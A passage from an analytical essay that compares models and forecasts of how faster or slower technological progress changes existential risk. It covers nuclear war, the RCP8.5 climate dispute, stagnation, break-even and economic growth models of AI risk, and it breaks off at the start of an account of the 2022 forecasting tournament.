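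William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes several ways in which technology could raise the risk of war. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects the other to retaliate. A state with highly effective missile defence could strike first without fearing retaliation, and a rival that saw this coming might attack before the defence was ready. Rapid growth could also let one great power overtake another, which might tempt the power losing its lead to fight while it still could.

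A much larger industrial base could make much larger arsenals affordable. Larger arsenals matter more for existential risk than for the chance of war. Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war was low partly because he knew of no scientifically established way that an all-out war with current arsenals would lead to human extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that today's arsenals would probably not cause a catastrophic nuclear winter (a long global cooling caused by smoke from burning cities), but that arsenals orders of magnitude larger could well do so.

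These are arguments about what could happen. Nobody has measured how the pace of technology affects the chance of nuclear war, and there have been too few nuclear wars to estimate the effect from history. Technology might even make war less likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI systems could enforce agreements that rival states can't currently trust each other to keep. But states would have to agree to this, whereas an arms race or a shift in the balance of power can happen without agreement. A faster pace therefore probably raises the estimated risk of nuclear war, but nobody knows by how much.

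### Climate change and the dispute over RCP8.5

Faster progress in clean technology lowers the risk from climate change. If solar power and batteries get cheaper quickly, countries burn less coal, oil and gas. A forecaster who expects slow progress will project higher emissions and more warming. Any projection of emissions therefore depends on the assumed pace of progress, as well as on climate policy and economic growth.

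One such projection, RCP8.5, has long been disputed. It is the highest of the four Representative Concentration Pathways, which are standard scenarios for greenhouse gases up to 2100. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian research centre, explains that RCP8.5 began as a high-emissions scenario but was widely described by scientists and journalists as "business as usual". It therefore became a baseline for many studies of climate damage. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, reported that a number of researchers criticised it for assuming a dramatic expansion in coal use. Such an expansion is plausible only if the alternatives to coal stay expensive or scarce.

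In January 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that it was misleading to call RCP8.5 business as usual. The climate scientist Michael Mann disagreed in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (2020). He pointed out that Hausfather had put the likely warming at only 3°C in a similar piece, compared with a more usual range of 3–5°C, and that an op-ed dismissing the need for rapid emission cuts had relied heavily on that piece.

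Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, defended RCP8.5 after finding that total carbon dioxide emissions, both past and expected up to 2050, agree better with it than with the other pathways of its generation. Hausfather and Peters had looked only at fossil fuel emissions, which leave out land use, and found a better match with the middle pathways. Supporters of the middle pathways also replied that a newer set of scenarios had middle pathways that fitted the total well. The disagreement was thus partly about which emissions to count. Even a perfect match up to 2050 would not settle which pathway is best for 2100, because fifty more years of progress in clean technology could make the pathways diverge widely.

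By 2024, Ord thought it clear that the world was not on RCP8.5 and was heading somewhere between the two lowest pathways. He lowered his view of the existential risk from climate change, since much of it comes from the worst cases. He also lowered it because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific panel, had narrowed its likely range for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord notes that the change in pathway came partly from efforts to cut emissions, while the narrower warming range came from learning more about a quantity that had not changed. So a fall in a risk estimate can mean that the world has become safer or that the old estimate was too high.

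The dispute greatly affects estimates of climate damage but has very little effect on AI's share of existential risk. If Ord's 1 in 1,000 for climate change were ten times higher, AI's share in his table would fall only from 60% to about 57%. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) explains why estimates of existential risk from climate change tend to be low. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), he says that extreme warming would be disastrous for poor tropical countries, but that richer countries could adapt and temperate regions would suffer much less, so it is hard to see how warming would directly end civilisation.

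Technological progress could in principle become fast enough to heat the planet by itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of fusion reactors that produce half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth. The reactors' waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees, regardless of carbon dioxide levels.

### Natural hazards and the cost of stagnation

Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards add very little risk at any pace of technological progress. Ord puts them at about 1 in 10,000 per century, so they would take about 100,000 years to add as much risk as he gives AI in one century. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that without advanced AI, technology would stagnate permanently, leaving people unable to deal with all the natural risks. That may be true, but a thousand-year delay would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the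 total risk, so natural hazards are a reason to develop advanced AI eventually but only a weak reason to hurry.

MacAskill's argument against stagnation is mainly about human-made dangers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he described a world that in fifty years can engineer pathogens but lacks the more advanced technology to defend against them. If progress stopped there and the risk were 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk over five centuries would be about 39%.

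He thinks stagnation is a real possibility because new ideas are getting harder to find. Einstein worked out special relativity in his spare time as a patent clerk, while finding the Higgs boson took a particle collider that cost billions. Research has kept up so far because the population has grown and a larger fraction of people have become researchers. But the population is forecast to level off at around 11 billion, and the fraction who do research can't grow forever.

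The obvious reply is that stagnation also delays dangerous inventions. If progress stops before anyone can engineer the pathogens, the world remains at a safer level of technology. To see how much the timing matters, suppose that at the present pace a new weapon will exist in 2050 and a complete defence in 2070, and that the risk is 0.1% a year in between.

| | Weapon | Defence | Total risk | Risk by 2100 |
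|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 2050 | 2070 | 2% | 2% |
| Everything twice as fast from 2026 | 2038 | 2048 | 1% | 1% |
| Weapon twice as fast, defence no faster | 2038 | 2070 | 3% | 3% |
| Progress stops from 2060 to 2560 | 2050 | 2570 | 41% | 5% |
| Progress stops from 2040 to 2540 | 2550 | 2570 | 2% | 0% |

Halting progress in 2060 would be a disaster, but halting it in 2040 would add no risk from this weapon. The example leaves out the other risks that build up during those five centuries. It also assumes one weapon with one perfect defence, when in reality inventions keep coming and most defences are partial. Still, it shows why "stagnation raises existential risk" is too simple. Anyone who makes that claim must believe the world is already in the dangerous gap, or will be by the time progress stops.

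The estimates for 2100 also leave out most of the downside of stopping in 2060. A forecaster who looks only as far as 2100 will tend to rate slow progress as safer than a forecaster who looks further ahead would.

Speeding everything up helps in this example because it shortens the gap between the weapon and the defence. But the gap grows if only the weapon arrives sooner, which could easily happen when the weapon needs only research while the defence also needs new laws, factories and equipment in every large building.

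### A century of invention in a decade

Three years after his book warned of stagnation, MacAskill and his co-author Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI would probably speed up technological progress. They observe that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort is growing much faster. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and efficiency improvements let the same computing power run about ten times as many equally capable systems each year, so the number of AI systems that can be run grows about 25-fold a year. Once AI does as much research as humans do, total research effort would start to grow at something like the AI rate, and the world could make a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. According to an online summary of the paper, they expect this even if computing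 power soon stops growing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be slower in fields where experiments are expensive or take a long time, such as drug development, but they expect computational biology to be among the faster fields. If they are right about both, researchers might learn how pathogens work long before they can get new treatments through clinical trials. However, attackers would need experiments too, and most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed in the laboratory despite having all the advice they wanted.

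People and institutions would not speed up to match faster technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to living through the inventions of the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If the Cuban missile crisis had happened ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been much riskier.

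They also expect new kinds of weapons, including swarms of insect-sized drones and the molecular nanotechnology that the 2008 survey covered. These would fall under the "other" or "unforeseen" risks in Ord's table, whose combined probability he puts higher than that of engineered pandemics. So if fast AI progress speeds up other technologies, a forecaster can't hold the estimates for those two categories constant.

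MacAskill and Moorhouse think the annual risk of global catastrophe would be significantly higher for many years, but they don't claim that fast progress is worse than ordinary progress overall. These positions are compatible because faster progress can raise the annual risk without changing the total. Suppose a century of invention brings a 9% risk from everything except AI. That is about 0.09% a year if the inventions arrive over a hundred years, and about 0.9% a year if they arrive in ten. The total rises only if people handle the dangers worse when they have less time, and it falls if defences arrive soon enough. Either way, an estimate for a short period would change a great deal. If the fast decade ran from 2030 to 2040, nearly all of the 9% would come before 2040, compared with little more than 1% at the ordinary pace.

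If MacAskill is right about both stagnation and AI, the pace of AI and the pace of other technology are more closely linked than they look. All technology is likely to advance slowly without advanced AI, and nearly all of it is likely to speed up once advanced AI arrives. A forecast that combines fast AI progress with biotechnology advancing at its usual rate therefore describes a transitional period that might last only a few years.

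### Which risks rise with AI

Ord's 2024 talk revisits his risk estimates after about five years of rapid AI progress. He thought the risk from climate change had gone down and the risk from nuclear war had gone up, but saw no clear overall direction for pandemics or AI. For AI, he weighed a more intense race between companies against better government oversight, and thought the move to language models had both good and bad effects. He gave no new numbers because he had usually rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had moved that far. A risk could therefore double without changing his table, which still gives AI 60% of the total.

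Fast AI progress probably raises the risks from engineered pandemics, new weapons and unforeseen inventions, and perhaps from nuclear war. It has little effect on the risk from natural hazards, and it could lower climate risk by improving clean technology. AI's share of total existential risk grows only if faster progress multiplies the risk from AI by more than it multiplies the combined risk from everything else.

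Ord's rounded estimates add up to about 19%, slightly more than his stated total, and AI's 10% is 53% of that sum. If faster progress raised the AI risk to 15% and the other risks stayed the same, AI's share would rise to about 63%. If the risks from other new technology doubled at the same time, AI's share would instead fall to 46%. It would stay at 53% if those risks rose by about half.

The evidence for an increase that large is fairly weak. The fivefold increase in the biological risk survey was for much smaller disasters, and the laboratory trial found at most a modest benefit to beginners. By contrast, the risk of an AI takeover is practically zero without advanced AI and rises to the full conditional risk once it arrives. A faster pace therefore probably raises AI's share of existential risk over periods in which it is uncertain whether advanced AI will arrive.

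Once advanced AI is nearly certain to arrive within the period, faster progress could leave AI's share of the total risk unchanged or reduce it. An earlier arrival then raises the AI risk only if it also raises the risk given that AI arrives, while the other risks may still rise because new inventions come sooner.

Forecasters also differ in how they classify a pandemic that someone causes with AI's help. Ord discusses it under pandemics, but another forecaster might call it an AI catastrophe. Moving half of Ord's engineered-pandemic risk to AI would raise AI's share from 53% to 61% without changing the overall risk.

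## Models that compare faster and slower progress

If advanced AI arrives earlier, people have less time to make it safe, but they may also spend fewer years exposed to other dangers that a safe AI could help prevent. Several researchers have built simple models to weigh these two effects. The models concern total existential risk, and none calculates how a change of pace affects AI's share of it, so readers have to infer that.

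### The break-even point

Nick Beckstead built the simplest of these models for Open Philanthropy. He starts from the 2008 conference survey, which he reads as a 5% risk of extinction from AI before 2100 and a 14% risk from everything else. He spreads the 14% evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, which gives about 0.16 percentage points a year. He assumes that these other risks become negligible once people have developed advanced AI safely. Under these assumptions, developing it safely a year sooner avoids about 0.16 percentage points of other risk.

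Beckstead couldn't think of a simple and reasonable way to estimate how much more dangerous an earlier arrival would make AI, so he calculated how large the increase would have to be to cancel the benefit:

$$\text{break-even increase}=\frac{\text{other risk per year}}{\text{AI risk}}=\frac{14/85}{5}\approx 3.29\%$$

This percentage is relative to the AI risk itself, so a one-year speed-up breaks even if it raises that risk from 5% to about 5.16%. If the increase is smaller, total risk falls. For a ten-year speed-up, the break-even increase is about 33%, which would raise the AI risk from 5% to 6.6%.

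Beckstead illustrates how someone might use the result by supposing that 20 more years of safety research would cut AI risk from 5% to 2.5%. Each year of speed-up would then add an average of 0.125 percentage points of AI risk and remove 0.164 percentage points of other risk, so going faster would be slightly safer.

The answer changes if the inputs come from Ord's table, where AI accounts for 10 percentage points of existential risk over a hundred years and everything else for about 9.

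| | 2008 survey | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Other risk avoided by a one-year speed-up | 0.16 points | 0.09 points |
| AI risk | 5% | 10% |
| Break-even increase in AI risk | 3.29% | 0.9% |
| AI risk added by a one-year speed-up, if 20 years of research would halve it | 0.125 points | 0.25 points |
| Change in total risk | down 0.04 points | up 0.16 points |

Someone with a fixed view about the value of safety research would therefore favour faster progress under the survey's estimates but slower progress under Ord's. Beckstead had little confidence in the survey's estimates and concluded only that the net effect seems unclear.

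The result is just as sensitive to the assumption that safe AI ends the other risks. Beckstead points out that people could still use nuclear weapons after advanced AI exists, although biological weapons might become much less dangerous. If AI only halved the other risks, the break-even increase using the survey's estimates would fall to about 1.6%, and delay would be the better choice in his example.

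The 14 points also have the opposite problem. If the survey's participants agreed that safe AI would end the other risks, and expected it in 2060, they must have thought that nearly all of the 14 points of risk would come before 2060. The rate would then be 0.31 points a year instead of 0.16, and the break-even increase would be about 6%. Nobody asked the participants whether they held these views, so the right rate is unknown.

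Beckstead lists several other limits of the model. If advanced AI is far enough away, losing a year of preparation may hardly matter. The same research may speed up AI much more if AI is twenty years away than if it is over a hundred years away. The model also leaves out who develops advanced AI first and in what political climate. Beckstead thought developers were more likely to put safety first in a relatively stable and peaceful world, which would be a reason to hurry if he expected the world to become less stable.

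### The value of a year's delay

McAleese reverses the question by considering a delay to superintelligent AI, and he estimates the number that Beckstead left open. He guesses that each year of safety research lowers the AI risk by one percentage point. Adding up the state risks in Ord's table (nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural hazards), he gets about 0.003 percentage points a year. By these estimates, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

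McAleese writes that if these were the only other risks, people could delay superintelligence by 1,000 years without much state risk building up. By his own figures, that delay would add about 3 percentage points of risk, which is not trivial. There would also be no reason to wait that long, since the AI risk would fall by one percentage point a year, from 50% to zero in 50 years.

The stronger argument for faster progress concerns the risks from new technologies. McAleese treats engineered pandemics and Ord's "other" and "unforeseen" human-made risks as step risks, and calculates that they total about 8% this century. Spread evenly over the century, that is 0.08 percentage points a year, about a twelfth of the one percentage point that a year of research is assumed to remove.

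So the conclusion rests almost entirely on the estimate that a year's research has a benefit of one point. McAleese calls this estimate very uncertain but says that being within a factor of ten of the truth is good enough, because existential risks differ by several orders of magnitude. That is true for the state risks, since a benefit of 0.1 points would still be about thirty times larger than 0.003. But it would only just exceed the 0.08 points from new technologies, and a small change in either number could reverse the answer. In Beckstead's example the benefit of a year's research is 0.125 points, an eighth of McAleese's figure, which explains much of the difference between the two models.

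McAleese also offers the rule of thumb that delay tends to reduce total risk if the AI risk is large compared with the other risks. This follows if research removes a fixed *fraction* of the AI risk each year, since a large risk then shrinks by more percentage points than a small one. The rule doesn't follow if research removes a fixed number of percentage points each year, as in his own estimate, because the effect of delay then depends only on whether that yearly reduction exceeds the yearly risk from other sources.

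If research does remove a fixed fraction of the remaining AI risk each year, the benefit of delay shrinks as that risk falls, and eventually waiting adds more risk than it removes. With Ord's figures and an AI risk that halves every 20 years, that point comes after about 39 years, when the AI risk is down to 2.6%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

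#### Which technology comes first

Step risks don't build up evenly, so an average rate can be badly misleading. Suppose a new technology will bring a one-off 3% risk in 2060, which a safe superintelligent AI could prevent if it already existed. With McAleese's figure of one percentage point a year for AI risk, the effect of delaying the AI depends on whether the delay pushes its arrival past 2060.

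| Arrival of AI moves | AI risk | Risk from the other technology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 2050 to 2052 | down 2 points | no change (prevented in both cases) | down 2 points |
| from 2059 to 2061 | down 2 points | up 3 points | up 1 point |
| from 2065 to 2067 | down 2 points | no change (faced in both cases) | down 2 points |

Beckstead makes the same point about a speed-up. If molecular nanotechnology is due in 2060 and advanced AI in 2050, bringing AI forward does not change the risk from nanotechnology.

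Some people conclude that AI should come as early as possible, so that it can help when the other technologies arrive. McAleese calls this the reordering strategy. He objects that it leaves less time for safety research, which could cancel the benefit or raise total risk.

### Time spent at each level of technology

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) is an economic analysis of technology as a whole. It examines how the speed of progress affects the probability that humanity *ever* suffers an existential catastrophe caused by its own activity, rather than comparing one arrival date with another.

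They begin with state risk. Let A be the level of technology, and suppose that the hazard rate depends only on this level, so that it can be written δ(A). A given level might include both the ability to engineer pathogens, which raises the hazard rate, and the ability to develop vaccines quickly, which lowers it. The cumulative risk H here covers all future time. As long as technology keeps advancing, it passes through each level exactly once, so the same total can be added up over levels of technology instead of over years:

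$$H=\int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt=\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

Here Ȧ is the speed at which technology is advancing when it reaches level A, so 1/Ȧ is the time spent at that level. If everything advances twice as fast, the world spends half as long at each level and faces half as much risk there.

A faster pace can therefore never increase the total in this model. If H is finite, acceleration makes it smaller. If H is infinite, a catastrophe is certain at the present pace, so acceleration can't raise the risk, and permanent acceleration may make survival possible. Permanent stagnation holds the hazard rate at a fixed level above zero forever, which makes an eventual catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs of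 the twentieth century again.

Faster progress can still raise the danger over the next few years. If the hazard rate is rising with technology, faster progress means reaching the more dangerous levels of technology sooner. In slides for a January 2025 talk, also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow down. Whether fast progress looks dangerous therefore depends on the period the estimate covers.

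### Richer societies and safety

Nothing so far explains why the hazard rate would ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that people will pay more for safety as they get richer. They imagine a planner who decides what fraction x of the largest possible consumption people actually enjoy. Society gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a profitable but dangerous process or by paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

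$$\delta=\bar\delta\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta},\qquad \beta>\alpha>0,\quad \beta>1$$

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. With x fixed, better technology makes the world more dangerous. But because β is larger than α, a society that kept its consumption constant and spent all the gains from new technology on safety could bring the hazard rate down.

While people are poor, extra consumption is worth more to them than extra safety, so the planner gives up none of it and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and the future they want to protect becomes more valuable, so the planner gives up a growing fraction of consumption for safety and the hazard rate falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed the same shape for pollution.

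The fall also has to be fast enough for the cumulative risk to stay finite. This depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a fairly standard value in economics. At that value, doubling someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth about 65% less to them.

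In their simulation, technology grows by 2% a year and the hazard rate today is 0.1% a year. It peaks about 25 years from now, and the probability of long-term survival is about 65%. They then suppose that technology leaps ahead by ten years overnight. The world skips the risk it would have faced in those ten years, which is

$$\int_0^{10}0.001\,e^{0.02t}\,dt\approx 0.011$$

This leap raises the probability of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Over the next ten years, however, it raises the risk from about 1.1% to 1.3%, because the world moves straight to a higher hazard rate.

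The simulation's formulas imply that the hazard rate eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year, so roughly two-thirds of the remaining risk comes more than a century from now. An estimate that stops at 2100 would leave out most of the risk.

The 65% figure is only illustrative, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner took the hazard rate from a well-known report on climate economics and chose some of the other values to make their graph clear. They also acknowledge that the planner unappealingly spends nothing on safety while the hazard rate is rising, which lasts until around 2049 in the simulation. They explain that a small change to the equation would fix this without affecting the long run.

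A planner who expects faster growth also has a reason to be more careful right away, because there is a better future to lose. In this model, policy strengthens the case for faster growth. A lasting acceleration shortens the time spent at each level of technology and may also make people more careful during that time.

### When the danger comes from change itself

The result is less clear for transition risk. To cover it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress as well as on the level of technology. Without any policy response, the equations are

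$$\delta=\bar\delta\,A^{\alpha}\dot A^{\zeta},\qquad H=\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\bar\delta\,A^{\alpha}\dot A^{\zeta-1}\,dA$$

The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to speed. The exponent in the second equation is ζ − 1 because faster progress also means less time at each level. If technology advances twice as fast, the hazard rate at each level is 2^ζ times as high but applies for half as long.

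| ζ | Hazard rate at double speed | Time at each level | Risk from the same stretch of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | unchanged | halved | 0.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | halved | 0.7 times |
| 1 | 2 times | halved | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | halved | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 4 times | halved | 2 times |

When ζ is 1, technological progress is like Russian roulette, in that the total risk depends on how many technologies are developed and not on how fast. The economist Charles Jones has used this assumption in models of dangerous technology, including AI. If ζ is below 1, developing two technologies at once is safer than developing them one after the other. If ζ is above 1, developing them together is more dangerous, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from the first before starting the second.

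If all the danger comes from change, a complete halt to technological progress is the safest option, because the world never reaches the later technologies. With a slowdown, the world still reaches them all, and whether it does so more safely depends on ζ.

With a good policy response, acceleration can lower the risk even when ζ is above 1, because faster progress gives the planner a reason to spend more on safety. Once that spending has started, a brief acceleration lowers the risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). That limit is 5 with the values from the simulation, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their equation overstates the benefit of acceleration. It assumes that a safety measure covers any number of simultaneous experiments at no extra cost. This is true of monitoring waste water for new diseases, but not of protective equipment, which each laboratory has to buy for itself.

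Nobody has measured ζ for AI. McAleese's view that each year of research makes AI safer implies that rushing adds risk, so it resembles a belief that ζ is above 1. A forecaster who thinks nobody can learn to control an AI system before it exists would put ζ closer to 1, because extra years of research beforehand would help little.

#### Early and late pauses

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) adds safety research to the same kind of accounting and applies it to AI alone. His model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that is better than top experts at nearly all intellectual work. Following the AI Futures Project, he assumes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% probability that humans irreversibly lose control. Half of the hazard comes from operating a system of a given ability, and half from moving to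 a more capable one.

Without safety research, slowing down can only make things worse in this model, because people spend longer with each dangerous system and still take every step to the next. With safety research, each month of work at the usual level of effort reduces all later hazard by 8.3%. A 12-month pause at the start cuts the later risk from 1.386 to 0.493 and adds only 0.018 to the cumulative risk, because the first systems aren't very dangerous. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%.

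The same pause would be harmful at the end of development. By then the most capable system adds about 0.6 to the cumulative risk for every month it operates, and little development remains that a pause could make safer. The model assumes that the danger ends when the 18 months of development are complete. So whether a delay helps depends on when it happens, which can't be seen from an average effect per year.

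Gan chose the productivity of safety research to make the model reproduce a judgement by the AI Futures Project, so the fall to 40% is not a finding. He notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk. He also assumes for this calculation that computing power does not grow during the pause, which excludes the hardware overhang.

Bostrom (2026) takes a different view of timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. According to the abstract, reproduced in a 2026 Marginal Revolution post of the same title, the best course under many assumptions is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. A late pause might be better if, as McAleese suggested, safety research becomes more productive nearer the time, a possibility that Gan also considers. But Bostrom asks which timing would be best for people alive today, who will die anyway if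 nobody finds a way to extend their lives. He explains in the paper's online version that he set aside the question of which timing would minimise existential risk. His willingness to accept a high probability of catastrophe is therefore not evidence that speed makes a catastrophe less likely.

### When only some technologies speed up

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result for state risk holds if everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together. It fails in their counterexample, where safety measures improve with time, however fast technology advances. The hazard rate is A × s, where A is the level of dangerous technology and s falls as safety measures improve. A grows as (1 + t)^k, and s shrinks as (1 + t)⁻².

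If k is 0.5, the cumulative risk over all time is 2, so humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving. If people speed up only the dangerous technology, so that k is 1.5, the cumulative risk becomes infinite and a catastrophe is certain, because the safety measures are as good as before but no longer keep pace with the danger.

This matters when comparing AI with other hazards, because people who disagree about the pace of progress usually disagree about AI in particular. If AI improves faster while laws, treaties and safety research move at their usual speed, the situation looks more like the counterexample than like uniform acceleration. Progress could become more uniform later, if AI speeds up research in every field, but people would first have to survive the uneven period.

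Uneven progress can also be an advantage. Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up those that protect against it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may do more good than changing the speed of all research. McAleese sees this approach as a solution to the ordering problem, because if people slow dangerous biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as AI, they can do more years of safety research without facing the other dangers first.

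Slowing dangerous technologies without slowing beneficial ones may be hard, because the same field often produces both. Open Philanthropy gives the example of nuclear engineering, which made nuclear war possible but also provides energy without fossil fuels. Slowing a technology also requires cooperation between countries that may not trust each other, and McAleese expects this to get harder if climate change or war makes them poorer or more hostile.

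The idea implies that an assumption about "the pace of technology" is too vague unless the forecaster specifies how fast dangerous technologies will advance relative to protective ones.

### Whether the danger ever passes

All these arguments for speed assume that there is a safer future and that faster progress can bring it sooner. In Beckstead's and McAleese's models, that safety comes from safe AI, and in the economic model it comes from wealth and good policy. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect such a future.

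Thorstad argues against the *time of perils* hypothesis, the idea that humanity is going through a short period of high risk, after which the risk will be very low. Harris's *Summary* (2023) of his paper puts the high-risk period at less than 50 centuries and the later risk at below 1% per century. Thorstad rejects the idea that growing wisdom will reduce the risk that far. Better coordination would probably not be enough, and governments are unlikely to become much more patient than their voters. Settling other planets would help against some dangers, but probably not against engineered pandemics or misaligned AI.

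He considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the hypothesis, but makes three objections to a 2020 version of the model that Aschenbrenner wrote alone. In that version, consumption causes the risk, but the most worrying dangers seem to come from technology. It also assumes that enough work on safety can control the risk. And even if the model correctly describes the best policy, real governments may not follow it.

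The first objection doesn't apply to the later model, because the hazard rate now depends directly on technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the model is robust to Thorstad's criticism, but his second objection still applies. They assume that β is larger than α, which means that society can always buy enough safety. If that is false, catastrophe is unavoidable in their model unless consumption falls to zero, and changing the pace of progress can't help. They make this assumption because survival would otherwise be impossible, but that isn't evidence that it is true.

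Thorstad leaves AI out of his argument. He mentions in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks, but says the question is too large for his paper. Commenters on Harris's post disagreed about whether this was fair. One replied that AI is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. Another thought it wishful to expect AI to reduce every other risk to almost zero permanently.

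If Thorstad is right, a catastrophe is almost certain eventually, and the pace of progress can affect only its timing, so faster progress could make it happen sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that when γ is below 1, which makes lasting survival impossible, acceleration can greatly shorten the expected life of civilisation, because a world that stagnated at a low level of technology might have lasted a very long time. The time of perils hypothesis therefore matters less for estimating risk by 2100 than for judging whether faster progress is safer overall.

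### Rivals instead of a planner

In reality there is no single planner, and competing companies and countries may develop a dangerous technology even when all of them would prefer to stop. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early version of the economic model, one commenter argued that fear of being conquered can lead a country to fund dangerous technology however rich it is, in which case wealth alone won't bring safety.

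Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two competing firms. Each earns more if its technology is further ahead, but each advance by the leader adds to the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so stopping development removes any further danger. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does.

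If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite level of technology, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and follow. But if firms learn of it too slowly, they may race until the disaster happens, even though both are behaving rationally. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, the only stable outcome is a race to disaster. Better monitoring doesn't always help, since it can lead each firm to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

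This model is simplified, since real companies also answer to governments, investors and their own staff. But it shows why the part of the economic argument about policy may fail for AI even if the equations are right. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy could be bad enough, for long enough, to reduce or reverse the benefit of acceleration, and they cite work arguing that current policy on existential risk is far from the best available.

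In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) model a planner who decides whether to develop AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. They find that the planner may prefer not to develop it when nobody can reduce the extinction risk to zero, but that this can change if human welfare can increase without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner has no such choice, because technology advances at the same rate whatever the planner does.

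In a December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) put the conclusion differently, arguing that if some risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, people don't have to choose between prosperity and safety. On this view, growth can also be too fast, which is relevant to AI. The 2024 simulation assumed growth of 2% a year, so it can't show what would happen if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade.

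### Inferring AI's share

AI's share can rise even when total risk stays the same. If a ten-year speed-up leaves Beckstead's total at 19%, the survey's estimates imply that AI risk rises from 5% to 6.6% while the other risks fall from 14% to 12.4%, so AI's share rises from 26% to 35%. Even if the earlier arrival didn't make AI more dangerous, its share would rise to 29%, because the other risks would have less time to build up. A forecaster therefore can't conclude that faster AI progress makes the world less safe just because it increases AI's share.

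The economic model allows a similar inference about faster progress in every field. Suppose that Ord's 10 points for AI and 9 points for everything else were totals over all future time, that AI is a transition risk with ζ equal to 1, and that the pace doubles. The AI risk would stay at 10 points, and the effect on the other 9 would depend on how much of that risk is state risk.

If all 9 points of non-AI risk are state risk, they fall to 4.5 points and AI's share of the total rises from 53% to 69%. If the state risks are only nuclear war, climate change and the other hazards that McAleese counts as such, the 9 points barely change and AI's share stays at 53%. If faster progress also makes the transition to AI more dangerous, with ζ at 1.5 for AI alone, the AI risk rises to about 14 points, and AI's share to about 76% in the first case and 61% in the second.

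Engineered pandemics are hard to classify. McAleese counts them as a step risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides also give a frontier virology laboratory as an example of transition risk, but their paper treats a widespread ability to engineer pathogens as part of the state of technology. Each description seems right for a different part of the danger. An accident during a new kind of experiment is a transition risk, whereas the risk that somebody misuses a well-known method recurs every year until defences improve. The larger this recurring risk is, the more a uniformly faster pace would raise AI's share.

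## What forecasting tournaments show about pace and risk

Most published estimates of existential risk come from one author's judgement or a single questionnaire. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more demanding exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants forecast both how fast several technologies would advance and how likely various disasters were. Some of the forecasts about pace can now be compared with what happened.

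### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts in fields related to existential risk. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But her tables show 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so she probably swapped the two figures.

Participants went through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons in teams, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations. It couldn't wait to see who was right about dates after 2030, so it used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and the best predictors got the highest scores.

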